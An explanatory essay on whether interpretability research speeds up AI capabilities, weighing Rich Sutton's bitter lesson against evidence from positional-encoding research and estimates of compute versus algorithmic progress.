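# The bitter lesson as a reply to the worry that interpretability research speeds up AI capabilities

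## What is the worry about interpretability, and what is the bitter-lesson reply?

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) research that explains a neural network's behaviour by examining its internals. Many interpretability researchers hope to find out whether an AI system is deceptive or otherwise dangerous before it does harm. In 2023 a number of safety researchers debated in public whether the same understanding would help other people build more powerful systems, and sooner than it helped anyone make systems safe. A common reply appeals to the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton's 2019 thesis that AI advances mainly through general methods that exploit growing amounts of computation, and that the ideas researchers build in by hand matter little in the long run. If that is right, insights into a network's internals should rarely improve the most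 capable systems.

### Neural networks and interpretability

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes a list of numbers as input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture or codes that stand for pieces of text, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear operation, such as replacing every negative value with zero. The resulting numbers, called the layer's activations, are the input to the next layer. After training, the weights stay fixed while the activations change with each input.

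Training sets the weights. The developers choose a training loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. For a language model, which learns to continue text, the usual loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the piece of text that actually came next. The loss is zero when *p* is 1 and grows as *p* falls. An algorithm called gradient descent calculates how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. No programmer writes the rules that the finished network follows, and people can't find those rules just by reading its billions of weights.

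Most of today's language models are transformers, a design that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. A transformer handles text as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and keeps a separate list of activations for each. Its characteristic component is attention. For each token, attention scores that token and every earlier one, converts the scores into proportions that add up to one, and mixes information from those tokens in these proportions. The activations for the word "it" can thus include information about the noun that "it" refers to. Each layer has several of these units, called attention heads, working in parallel. Because attention compares every token with all the earlier ones, the amount of computation grows with the square of the text's length, and researchers have looked for substitutes that need less computation almost since the transformer appeared.

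Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers are doing. They may search for the inputs that make a particular unit respond most strongly, or test whether information such as the grammatical subject of a sentence can be read off from the activations at a given layer. They may also alter the activations as the network runs and see how its output changes. In image-processing networks, researchers found units in the early layers that respond to edges, and later layers that combine them into detectors for more complex shapes. In "mechanistic" interpretability, the most ambitious version, researchers try to recover the algorithm that the network has learned, in terms a person could follow step by step.

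### The worry

A capability spillover, or capabilities externality, occurs when safety research makes AI systems more capable or makes their existing capabilities cheaper. Its importance depends on how fast capabilities advance relative to our understanding of AI. Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that nobody can stop the technology's progress, but that people can change the order in which they build things. Anyone who shares that view would want good tools for understanding AI to arrive before the most dangerous systems do. A spillover that brings those systems forward leaves less time to develop the tools.

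In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, argued that interpretability researchers should be ready to keep some of their findings private. He supported interpretability and ranked it among the best kinds of research that many people can pursue step by step, but he found it "entirely plausible" that a better understanding of modern systems would help others make them significantly more capable. He guessed that the field was not close to such insights and that secrecy would hinder its growth. But he also expected that a field successful enough to matter would find serious capability improvements before it delivered safety, so researchers would need to start working in private some time before then. He proposed a network across organisations whose members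 would share results freely with one another and promise not to use them to advance the frontier of AI capabilities. He thought it was much more urgent to keep direct capabilities work private.

In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan (2023) treat the worry as a practical question about which findings to release. They expect interpretability to help capabilities because people can improve a system more easily when they understand it better, as biology has shown in medicine. They concede that there is little sign of this in the history of AI, where most capability advances came from a mixture of high-level insight and trial and error, and very few came from studying the internals of particular networks. This does not reassure them much, because they think a tool's value for capabilities is likely proportional to its value for alignment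 (the task of making AI systems pursue what their developers intend). Interpretability may have contributed little so far only because it lags too far behind the leading systems to be of much use for either purpose, and that could change once the field catches up.

They advised showing work to a few trusted people first if it could greatly advance capabilities, and publishing the rest widely. They also warned against inferring too much from past releases. A few publishing decisions account for most of the impact, so a researcher who has released five minor results without harm knows little about what a major one would do.

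The researchers whose opinions Hobbhahn and Chan collected disagree mostly about how good interpretability will become. A respondent who signed as Lucius attributed the lack of capability gains to the weakness of current methods. Lucius thought proper alignment probably requires understanding language models well enough to write one by hand in C, without numerical optimisation, that performs roughly as well as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Lucius saw little indication that current architectures, which people had found largely by guesswork, were anywhere near the limit of what existing hardware and data allow, so understanding at that level could bring very large improvements. Neel Nanda, who works on mechanistic interpretability, agreed that real success would probably help both safety and capabilities, but he considered interpretability far better on balance than most capabilities work and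 opposed secrecy. Stephen Casper observed that many techniques for making networks easier to interpret also make them worse at their tasks.

*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* (2023) is a forum post about a language-model architecture whose designers had drawn on interpretability. One commenter argued that even an interpretability advance equally suited to capabilities and alignment will mostly benefit capabilities, because capabilities are the easier problem and more people work on them. Another commenter replied that one more route to capabilities adds little if they are easier because many routes already lead there, while a single good route to alignment could help a great deal if alignment is hard because nobody has found one that works. This reply does not depend on the bitter lesson, but it similarly implies that the number of people who could use a finding is a poor guide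 to how much it helps them.

### Sutton's bitter lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) draws one main conclusion from seventy years of AI research: general methods that exploit computation are the most effective in the end, by a large margin. Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, attributes this to the continuing exponential fall in the cost of computation, a generalised form of Moore's law. Most researchers work as if the computation available to them were constant, in which case building human knowledge into a system is one of the few ways to improve it. But over a period only slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computation becomes available, and a method that can use it overtakes the one that people had refined by hand.

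He supports this with four cases.

- In chess, most researchers had pursued methods based on a human understanding of the game. The program that defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive, deep search through possible moves, with special hardware and software.
- In Go, researchers spent enormous effort on avoiding search by means of human knowledge of the game. Success came some twenty years after chess, from search at scale together with self-play, in which a program plays against itself and learns to estimate how good a position is.
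- In speech recognition, the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored a competition in the 1970s. Some entrants used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Statistical methods that did much more computation won, and deep learning later went further in the same direction.
- In computer vision, early methods looked for edges, for simple solid shapes or for image features that people had designed by hand. Modern networks discard all this, keep only convolution and a few built-in invariances, and perform much better.

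Sutton draws a pattern from these cases. Researchers build their knowledge into a system, which helps in the short term, but the benefits level off and the built-in knowledge may even hold back further work. A breakthrough then comes from scaling up search and learning. The argument depends on the levelling off. Suppose a hand-made refinement halves the computation a system needs. If it does so at every scale, it stays useful as computation gets cheaper, because a developer can use both and remain ahead by a factor of two. The general method overtakes only if the refinement's advantage shrinks as computation grows, or if the refinement makes it harder to use more computation. Sutton says this happens because the human-knowledge approach tends to complicate methods and make them less suited to exploiting computation. He adds that the two approaches need not conflict in principle, but in practice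 time spent on one is taken from the other.

The essay has limits as evidence. Sutton chose the four cases himself and did not count cases that went the other way. The vision example also supports the lesson less clearly than it seems to, because humans designed convolution. Convolution applies the same small filter at every position in an image, on the assumption that an object looks much the same wherever it is. That assumption lasted through decades of cheaper computation. So the lesson allows some built-in structure to last, but it gives no way to tell in advance which structure will. All four cases also concern knowledge about a domain such as chess or speech, whereas interpretability supplies knowledge about the network itself, so applying the lesson to interpretability is a further step.

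### The reply and its premises

Chan took that step in a comment under *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*. The architecture, H3, promised to handle longer texts than transformers with less computation. The post's author doubted that H3 would bring advanced AI much closer, but took it as a sign that the worry has some truth. Chan thought it should hardly change anyone's mind. Other authors had credited earlier interpretability work for capability advances, but as far as Chan knew, none of those advances had contributed to a state-of-the-art model or held up as models were scaled up. Chan wrote that the bitter lesson "applies to almost all attempts to build additional structure into neural ...".

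Someone then asked what the exceptions were, besides attention. The answer listed residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output, so information can bypass the layer), better ways of encoding each token's position, and layer normalisation (which rescales activations to keep them in a workable range). Some form of each is standard in current language models. "Almost all" thus describes the number of attempts, and the few that succeed could still end up in every leading system. Chan acknowledged that, because so few advances last, each case carries little information and a single lasting one could have a very large effect. Chan did not conclude that researchers should publish everything.

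An earlier forum commenter had argued from the field's track record without invoking the bitter lesson. Another participant had argued that successful interpretability tools would be debugging tools, of a kind that engineers in other fields use to work much faster. The commenter asked for one example of a substantial state-of-the-art advance in which transparency research (another name for interpretability) had played a decisive part, and summed up the field's record as "pretty much zero capabilities externalities". The commenter also held that researchers can test for such effects by measuring a model's general performance and some aspect of safety, such as how well they detect hidden malicious behaviour, and seeing which of the two a technique improves. This is a sensible check on a technique's immediate effect, but it cannot detect what Soares fears, which is that a published finding gives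 somebody else the idea for a better design a year or two later.

The reply needs the bitter lesson as well as the record of few successes, because that record fits two explanations equally well, and they lead to different forecasts. Hobbhahn and Chan considered the explanation that interpretability has so far been too weak to help anyone, in which case spillover into capabilities should grow as the field improves. The bitter lesson's explanation is that insight can produce improvements but scaling makes most of them irrelevant. Spillover could then stay low even when interpretability becomes good. Safety might still benefit, because a tool that reveals deception can be worth having without competing with a larger training run.

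Nobody in these discussions set the argument out in steps. A reconstruction that does justice to it has three premises.

P1. Most growth in AI capability comes from more compute (the computation that goes into training), more data, and general methods that use them.

P2. Most of the remaining growth comes from empirical search, in which researchers try variants and keep the ones that score best, without an explanation of why they work.

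P3. Methods that researchers base on insight into a network's internals seldom survive scaling. Their advantage shrinks or vanishes as training compute grows.

Conclusion. The expected capability spillover of a typical interpretability paper is small.

To see how the premises support the conclusion, it helps to break the expected spillover of a paper into factors:

expected spillover = *a* × *s* × *g* × *n*

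Here *a* is the probability that someone derives a change in design or training from the paper, *s* is the probability that the change still helps at the scale of the leading models, *g* is the size of the gain if it does, and *n* is the share of that gain that other people's work would not have produced anyway. P2 gives a reason to think that *a* is low. It also gives a reason to think that *n* is low, since a field that tries many variants may find the same change without the paper. P3 is the claim that *s* is low. P1 provides a comparison for *g*, because a gain that looks impressive on its own may be minor beside a year's growth in compute.

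None of the premises limits *g*. Suppose, for illustration, that one interpretability paper in a thousand leads to a lasting change that nobody else would have found, and that the change halves the compute needed for a given capability. The typical paper then has no spillover, but a field that publishes a thousand papers should expect one such halving. So the conclusion about a typical paper can be true even if the field's total effect is considerable, and someone deciding whether to publish an unusually deep result cannot rely on that conclusion.

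P1 is a claim about how much of the growth in capability comes from each source, so measurement could refute it. A finding that most of the growth over some period came from particular changes in design or training, and would have come without additional compute or data, would refute P1. A fair test has to credit improved algorithms separately from the compute and data they use. Attention, for example, is both a general method and a specific invention, and if every successful invention counted as a "general method" after the fact, no finding could count against P1.

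P2 is about where improvements come from. It would be false if leading developers had got most of their gains from changes that somebody derived from an earlier explanation of what was happening inside existing networks. This is hard to establish, because researchers often supply a tidy rationale for something they found by trying things out, and crediting earlier work as inspiration does not show that the work was necessary. Better evidence would be a prediction, made before the experiment, that a specific change would help, with an explanation of why.

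One commenter under Soares's post believed something close to P2, that most modern advances other than scale came from people tinkering with architectures. The commenter had seen only two papers, both from one laboratory, in which interpretability led to an advance in language models. But the commenter had also heard the argument that tinkering gets harder and more expensive as models grow, and that researchers might then turn to interpretability for ideas. In that case, P2 could be true of past advances but not of future ones.

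P3 would be false if changes that came from studying internals kept or increased their advantage as training compute rose, and if developers used them in their most capable models. One such change would not be enough, because the claim is only that this "seldom" happens. A long list of failures would not confirm P3 without a comparison to changes found in other ways, because most ideas for improving neural networks fail at scale, whatever their source. If one in fifty changes based on insight survives, and so does one in fifty found by blind search, then changes based on insight are no more likely to fail, and the bitter lesson adds nothing to the argument.

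Chan has become less confident on this point. In March 2024, in *LawrenceC's Shortform*, Chan discussed Mamba, a newer architecture that trained as efficiently as transformers and whose designers named mechanistic interpretability among their inspirations. Chan still doubted that interpretability deserved much of the credit, but Chan and Nanda's earlier argument, that advances of this kind were extremely unlikely to improve frontier models, now felt "substantially weaker" to Chan.

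## Does the bitter lesson apply to understanding what a network has learned?

A researcher who programs a vision system to look for edges builds in a belief about images, which is what Sutton warns against. Researchers who find edge detectors in a trained network are learning what gradient descent produced, which may contradict what they believed. So P3, the premise that changes based on insight into a network's internals seldom survive scaling, does not follow directly from the essay. Whether the lesson applies depends mostly on how people use the insight.

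### Discovering and containing

Sutton ends his essay by asking for agents "that can discover like we can" instead of agents "which contain what we have discovered". He wants researchers to build in only "meta-methods", such as search and learning, that can find complex structure without help. He wants them to leave out content, such as simple ideas about space, objects or symmetries, because the world is endlessly complex.

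A circuit, a group of units that together carry out one step of a network's computation, is also content. If a researcher builds it into the next network, that network contains it from the start, so Sutton's objection applies even though gradient descent, not a person, discovered the circuit. The objection does not apply when studying a network's internals reveals a fault in the learning process. Suppose a researcher sees that half the units in a layer output zero for every input. Gradient descent cannot adjust the weights of these units, so they never learn anything. A change that keeps them active adds no knowledge of any subject but makes the network better able to discover things, which is what Sutton wants.

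Sutton also calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and advises against looking for simple ways to think about them. If this is true of trained networks, mechanistic interpretability will mostly fail, so it will do little for either capabilities or safety. Defenders of the field can't rely on Sutton's claim, because they need interpretability to succeed without advancing capabilities much.

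### Four uses of an insight

People can turn an insight into a better system in at least four ways.

- They can add a domain prior, which is an assumption about the subject matter. If the units of an image network suggest that some symmetry matters, a designer can build that symmetry into the next network. Sutton warns against exactly this, and it makes no difference that the designer got the idea from a network.
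- They can add structure that copies a learned circuit, as some designers did with induction heads (attention heads that help a model continue a pattern it has already seen). Sutton does not discuss this, but his argument against agents that contain discoveries covers it.
- They can remove an obstacle to learning, such as the inactive units above. His argument favours this.
- They can choose data or settings, for example by tracing an unwanted behaviour to certain training examples and dropping them. The network's design stays the same, and the essay gives no verdict.

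One change can fit two of these descriptions, so a measurement is more useful than a label. A developer can train the old and new designs at several scales and measure how many times as much compute the old one needs to match the new one. This factor is the change's compute-equivalent gain. Suppose it is 2 in small runs. If it falls to 1.1 in runs a hundred times larger, the change's advantage is fading, as the bitter lesson predicts. If it stays at 2, the change keeps its value, and if it rises to 3, insight and scale reinforce each other. The comparison has to be in compute rather than loss because loss falls more and more slowly as compute grows. A small difference in loss between two large runs can therefore represent more compute than a bigger difference between two small ones.

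An advantage can matter even if it eventually fades. Michael Nielsen, a physicist and writer, objects that Sutton's claim about what works "ultimately" could refer to five years or a hundred. The chess computer that beat Kasparov in 1997 searched about 200 million positions per second, but it also evaluated them with roughly 8,000 features, many drawn from expert knowledge of chess. Nielsen guesses that a program that taught itself would have lost to it at the time. For anyone who expects dangerous AI within a few years, an advantage that lasts five years is therefore a real spillover. Nielsen also quotes Danilo Rezende of Google DeepMind, who thought that the lesson applied more where domain knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically, and that built-in symmetries had contributed to rapid progress in protein folding and some areas of physics.

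### Potts's answer

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Christopher Potts, who works on interpretability at Stanford, replies directly to the bitter lesson. He does not dispute that highly customised systems lose to methods that rely on scale, but he denies that a proposal informed by interpretability has to be highly customised. His example is positional encodings, which tell a transformer the order of its tokens. He credits "careful study of the Transformer and its learned representations", which he calls interpretability "in a broad sense", with showing researchers the limits of the early encodings and leading them to more scalable ones. The new encodings helped make today's long context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once) possible.

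The papers behind these encodings show much less study of learned representations than this suggests. Attention alone does not account for word order, so the 2017 transformer added a fixed pattern of numbers, calculated from sine waves, to each token's activations to mark the token's absolute position (first, second, third and so on).

Shaw, Uszkoreit and Vaswani (2018), in *Self-Attention with Relative Position Representations*, adjusted the attention scores according to the distance between two tokens. They treated all distances beyond a limit alike, because they guessed that exact distance stops mattering there and hoped this would help the model cope with longer sequences. They judged the result by translation quality and did not examine a trained network's internals. On BLEU, which scores a translation by its overlap with human ones, their smaller model gained 0.3 points from English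 to German and 0.5 from English to French, while the larger gained 1.3 and 0.3. The benefit grew with model size for one language pair and shrank for the other, which is too little evidence to settle how it scales.

Rotary encodings, which Jianlin Su and colleagues introduced in 2021, came from algebra. To score a pair of tokens, attention multiplies two lists of numbers, the query of one token and the key of the other, and adds up the products. Kim, Min and Cho (2022), in *TransforMatcher*, retrace the derivation. It starts from the requirement that the score of a query at position *m* and a key at position *n* should depend on position only through *m* − *n*, and then solves for an encoding with that property. In two dimensions, one can write the query and the key as complex numbers q and k and rotate each by an angle proportional to its position:

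score = Re[(q · e^(imθ)) · (k̄ · e^(−inθ))] = Re[q · k̄ · e^(i(m−n)θ)]

Here Re takes the real part, k̄ is the complex conjugate of k, and θ sets the speed of rotation. Only the difference in position remains. Longer lists are made of many such pairs, each with its own speed. The evidence that the method worked was again its performance on tasks. *The What, Why, and How of Context Length Extension Techniques*, a 2024 survey, reports that it scored higher than the original transformer on translation and clearly beat Google's language model BERT on three of six datasets.

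Press, Smith and Lewis (2021), in *Train Short, Test Long*, found the weakness of the sine-wave encoding by running models on longer texts than they had trained on. A model trained on 512 tokens improved with up to 20 extra tokens and got worse after 50. With rotary encodings, it improved with up to 200. Their own method, ALiBi, subtracts a penalty from each attention score in proportion to the distance between tokens. They first let training set the size of the penalties, but those models did not handle longer texts well, so they tried about ten sets of values by hand and kept the best. In this case, people found values by trial and error that training had failed to find. For rotary encodings, however, *LeRoPE* (2026) reports an improvement from making the rotation speeds learnable.

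The step to long context windows relied on mathematics too. *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation* (Chen, Wong and colleagues, 2023) studied Meta's LLaMA models, which took 2,048 tokens. Beyond that length the models predicted text about as badly as untrained ones. A rotary attention score is a sum of waves that depend on the distance between tokens. When the researchers fitted such a sum to random points, it stayed roughly between −1 and 1 inside the training range but could exceed 8,000 outside it. So they scaled down the positions in longer texts to fit the old range, for example halving every position number to double the window. After 1,000 steps of further training the models could use up to 32,768 tokens, whereas more than 10,000 steps without the change had extended the window only to 2,560. The researchers based their explanation on the formula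 and a simulated curve, and did not examine a trained model's activations. A blogger had independently published the same idea, so the field would have had it anyway.

### Where inspection did contribute

Researchers inspected network internals only late in this history. *P-Transformer* (2022) describes a system for translating whole documents. Its designers probed a trained model's activations and found that information about relative position faded quickly for distant tokens. This showed them where to use an existing technique, relative encodings, which they added to the attention layers.

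The best example in support of Potts is Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*. The researchers showed that rotary encodings weaken attention between distant tokens when queries and keys are constant, but not when they are random. Many people had believed that this weakening was why the encodings help. The researchers then measured how large the queries and keys were at each rotation speed in Gemma 7B, one of Google's open-weight models. A few heads used the fastest rotations to attend to a fixed position, such as the previous token. Most of the activity was in the slowest rotations, which the researchers took to carry meaning, since they hardly change over short distances. Over a long text, however, a slow rotation eventually disturbs the match between a query and its key. The researchers reasoned that a model should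 do no worse, and perhaps better, if its slowest pairs of dimensions did not rotate at all. They called this p-RoPE, where *p* is the share of pairs that still rotate, and tested it by training models with two billion parameters (weights). Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better.

| Pairs that rotate | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Perplexity on FlanV2 (instruction data) |
|---|---|---|
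| None | 4.859 | 6.643 |
| Fastest 25% | 4.530 | 6.511 |
| Slowest 75% | 4.459 | 6.468 |
| All | 4.463 | 6.443 |
| Fastest 75% | 4.441 | 6.442 |

This is the kind of evidence that would count against P2, because the explanation came before the experiment. The gain is small, about half a percent on Wikipedia text and almost nothing on the other dataset. The researchers tested one model size and texts of up to about 8,000 tokens, so the experiment cannot show how the benefit changes with compute.

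Google DeepMind later used the idea in its Gemma 4 models. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), they rotate only a quarter of the pairs in their global layers, the ones that attend to the whole text. The report credits Barbero and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google DeepMind. Rotating a quarter of the pairs did worse than rotating all of them in the 2024 experiment, but most layers in Gemma 4 attend only to nearby tokens and keep full rotation. Google DeepMind presents p-RoPE together with other changes that save memory, so p-RoPE's separate effect on quality is unclear.

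Other developers have removed the encoding from their global layers altogether. In *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention*, Dawes, Alonso and colleagues (2026) trace a shift from full rotation to p-RoPE to no encoding, most recently in Moonshot's Kimi K3, and explain why using no encoding can work. Suppose a local layer averages each token with the 63 before it. Neighbouring outputs then share 63 of their 64 terms and distant outputs share none, so later layers can infer distance from how similar two tokens' activations are. In models with up to about 350 million parameters, this signal was present before training and grew stronger during it. Developers had made the design work at scale before this explanation appeared. The shift also fits the bitter lesson, because a scheme that the network partly learns replaced one that people derived by algebra, although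 people still chose the local layers.

Potts is right that a proposal can be simple and general and still last. Relative encodings became standard in large language models, and ALiBi takes only a few lines of code. But his example supports a weaker claim about interpretability than the one he makes. Researchers developed these encodings mainly through algebra, tests of behaviour, and trial and error, while the study of trained internals produced a late refinement. If every analysis of a formula or a benchmark score counted as interpretability, the worry about capability spillover would apply to machine-learning research in general.

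### Human knowledge in the training data

The lesson is harder to apply to data. Anna Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, separates two readings of Sutton. The "soft" reading is that approaches relying on human knowledge have historically lost to those relying on computation. The "hard" reading is that "scale is all you need". Rogers doubts that many language researchers seriously hold the hard reading, and questions whether language models fit the soft one. Sutton was writing about the knowledge of the people who build a system, but a language model also takes in the knowledge of everyone who wrote its training text. A chess program can generate unlimited games by playing itself, whereas a language model depends on text that people wrote. In slides for the same piece, Rogers argues that text from another model does not remove this dependence,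 because a model can learn from it what a summary looks like, but not new facts.

Rogers points out that developers now compare mixtures of training data and keep the ones that do best on chosen benchmarks. She sees this as similar to the older practice of writing hundreds of rules by hand. If she is right, some of what falls under scale in P1 is human knowledge that people have selected, and knowing which examples a model needs could stay valuable as compute grows. Rogers calls for efficient and faithful data attribution, which traces a model's behaviour to its training examples. Her main aim is to reward the people who contribute knowledge, but a developer could use the same tool to choose better data. Her argument is weaker for mathematics and programming, where software can check an answer and a model can learn from its own attempts.

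Sutton is undecided about language models too. In the September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told him that people cite his essay to justify scaling them up. Sutton replied that the models clearly exploit massive computation but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models another example of methods built on human knowledge losing to more general ones. So on his view, their success doesn't clearly support P1.

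Sutton also told Patel that gradient descent solves the problems in the training data but does nothing to make a network generalise well to new ones. When networks do generalise, he said, it is because researchers "fiddle with it until they find a way". That supports P2, since fiddling is empirical search. But it also means human choices about the learning process matter a great deal, and better understanding might improve those choices. Sutton described the lesson as an observation about seventy years of history that need not hold for the next seventy. Patel asked whether hand-crafted solutions might become worthwhile once AI systems do the research, because the number of researchers would then grow with compute. Sutton was unconvinced, noting that AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught game program, had improved on its predecessor by dropping human knowledge.

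### A copied circuit is still hand-built

The best defence of the reply is that interpretability does read out what a network learned by itself, but that this does not help improve capabilities. A circuit is the solution that gradient descent found for a network of a certain size trained on certain data. A larger network may learn a better one, and building in the old circuit makes that harder. Even if the larger network would learn the same circuit, it may do so early in training, so copying the circuit would save a smaller share of the compute as training runs get longer. The copied circuit may also run slowly on existing hardware. All three effects would make the compute-equivalent gain fall as training grows, as it does for hand-written chess rules. This is a good argument about copied circuits, and experiments at several scales could test it.

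The bitter lesson has much less force against the other uses of insight. Barbero and colleagues removed a constraint and let training determine how the network used the freed pairs, and there is no obvious reason a larger network would benefit less from that. A defender can answer that a developer could have found p-RoPE without understanding anything, by training models with five values of *p* and keeping the best. That may be true, but the answer relies on empirical search taking little compute, not on the bitter lesson. It is also weaker for changes that have many possible variants or that help only large models, because testing those takes more compute.

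## How much of AI progress has come from compute, and how much from better algorithms and data?

Researchers have measured P1, the premise that AI capability grows mostly through more compute, more data and general methods that use them, more closely than any other part of the reply. They estimate that from 2012 to 2023, raw compute contributed more to AI progress than software, their term for better algorithms and data together. Since 2024, software has probably contributed more.

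### Software in units of compute

Better software has no natural unit, so researchers measure it by its compute-equivalent gain. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, write this gain as a function, f(C), of the compute C that the old method uses:

operations the new method needs = C / f(C)

An innovation is scale-dependent if f(C) changes with C. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain of the software in use.

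For example, a developer trains a model, then a year later trains another with four times as many operations and new software that needs only a third of the compute for the same result. Effective compute has grown by a factor of 4 × 3 = 12. Because the two factors multiply, we use logarithms to calculate each one's share of the growth. Compute accounts for log 4 / log 12, or 56%, and software for the other 44%.

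### The record from 2012 to 2023

Gundlach and colleagues start from an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024), who analysed hundreds of historical language models. In that estimate, better software cut the compute needed for a given level of performance about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, while raw training compute grew about ten million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, raw compute accounted for about 62% of the growth in effective compute and software for 38%.

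These estimates come from statistics, not experiments. Researchers collect models with known performance, training compute and release date, fit a formula to them, and credit software with the improvement over time that compute does not explain. Parker Whitfill objected in 2025 that the estimates can be wrong if compute and software quality are correlated. If the laboratories with the best algorithms also train the largest models, the formula cannot be used to separate the effect of algorithms from that of compute. Gundlach and colleagues report that Whitfill's correction may shrink the estimated progress by about a factor of ten. With a total gain of 2,200-fold instead of 22,000-fold, compute's share would be 68%.

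A 2026 newsletter from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, puts the possible error higher. Its author had assumed in an earlier paper that all laboratories have equally good software at any given time, and concedes that this is clearly false. Software's true growth rate could be up to nine times slower than estimated, although it could also be faster. If growth on the logarithmic scale were nine times slower than Ho and colleagues estimated, software's gain over the whole period would be only about threefold, and almost all of the growth would come from compute.

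### Small refinements and two large changes

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They trained a small transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped one modern component at a time for an alternative, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach a fixed loss.

| Modern component | Alternative | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling activations before each block of the network | Rescaling them after it | 1.87 |
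| AdamW, a rule for updating the weights | Plain gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding | Sine-wave encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a non-linear operation | GeLU, an older one | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler way of rescaling | Layer normalisation | 1.09 |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Other common schedules | under 1.05 |

Removing components one by one exaggerates what each contributed. When the researchers reverted four components together to approximate a 2017 transformer, the modern version was better by a factor of 1.33, whereas multiplying the separate gains gives 3.55. They suspect that an old component does worse in a modern design than it did among the parts it was made for.

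They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the design that most language models used before 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute. The researchers then multiplied this by rough figures from other studies: 2 for mixture of experts, in which only a few parts of a large network run for each token; 3 for better datasets; and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The product is about 76, far below 22,000.

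The missing gain appeared when they trained each design at several sizes. They fitted the results to a power law:

loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

The 1.9 is an estimate of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. A and α are constants for each design, and a larger α means that the loss falls faster as compute grows. For the LSTM α was 0.067, for the 2017-style transformer 0.089, and for the modern one 0.093. Setting the loss of the LSTM equal to that of the modern transformer and solving for the gain gives

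f(C) ∝ C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) ≈ C^0.28

Every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute thus nearly doubles the transformer's advantage. That advantage was a factor of 7.9 when the loss was 3.4 above the floor, and 29 when it was 2.5 above. Extrapolating to the compute budgets of 2017 gives a factor of about 77.

The two transformers, by contrast, had nearly equal values of α, so the refinements made after 2017 gave roughly the same modest benefit at every size in the experiment. This fits neither Sutton's pattern, in which the benefit of a hand-made refinement levels off, nor the idea that clever improvements accumulate rapidly.

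Another scale-dependent change was in the rule for dividing compute between model size and training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues published a rule under which a hundred times the compute would go to a model about 29 times as large, trained on only 3.5 times as much text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow about equally, or roughly tenfold each in this example. This is called the Chinchilla rule, after the model they trained to test it. The two rules nearly agree for small training runs but diverge for large ones. Gundlach and colleagues calculated that, at the scale of 2023, following the older rule would have taken 3.7 times as much compute as following the newer one, but they do not know how many developers followed it.

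At 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a notable model of 2023, the gains are:

- 352 for the step from LSTMs to transformers that follow the older rule
- 3.7 for the change to the Chinchilla rule
- 2.6 for everything else they counted

The unrounded product is about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, the switch to transformers accounts for 72% of it, and both scale-dependent changes together account for 88%. Ho and colleagues' estimate is 6.5 times as large. Better data, better tokenisers or many small innovations could explain the gap, as could an error in the fitted curves.

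These curves are weak evidence for such an exact total. The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and compute reached only about 10¹⁸ operations for the transformers and stayed below 10¹⁷ for the LSTMs. When the researchers changed the difference between the two values of α by 25% in either direction, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860, and another reasonable way of making the same change gave anything from 17 to 2.16 million. The Epoch AI newsletter, discussing a version that ran the curves to 10²³ operations and found a gain of over 20,000, called this "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". The LSTMs may also have performed worse than they could have, since few people have worked out the best settings for large ones. The finding that two changes account for most of the gain is more reliable than the total, because it held in all of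 these variations.

### The choice of baseline

If the gain from an innovation grows with compute, the measured speed of software progress depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts transformers with the same design but more training compute each year. The compute-equivalent gain of the series rises by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at 2 when measured against an ordinary transformer. Because the design never changes, all of the apparent software progress against the LSTM comes from larger training runs.

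This matters for P1 because the usual accounts book such growth under software. The seven orders of magnitude of raw compute can be set beside the 3,360-fold gain, with the scale-dependent changes kept apart:

| Source of growth, 2012–2023 | Orders of magnitude | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Raw compute | 7.0 | 66% |
| Scale-dependent changes | 3.1 | 30% |
| Other software | 0.4 | 4% |

The gains in the middle row can't be credited entirely to either compute or algorithms. The switch to transformers would have brought much less without the growth in compute, and the compute would have brought much less if developers had used it to train LSTMs. The researchers estimate that at 10¹⁶ operations, all the software progress of the period may be worth only a factor of 20, less than the factor of about 32 that Moore's law alone delivers in ten years.

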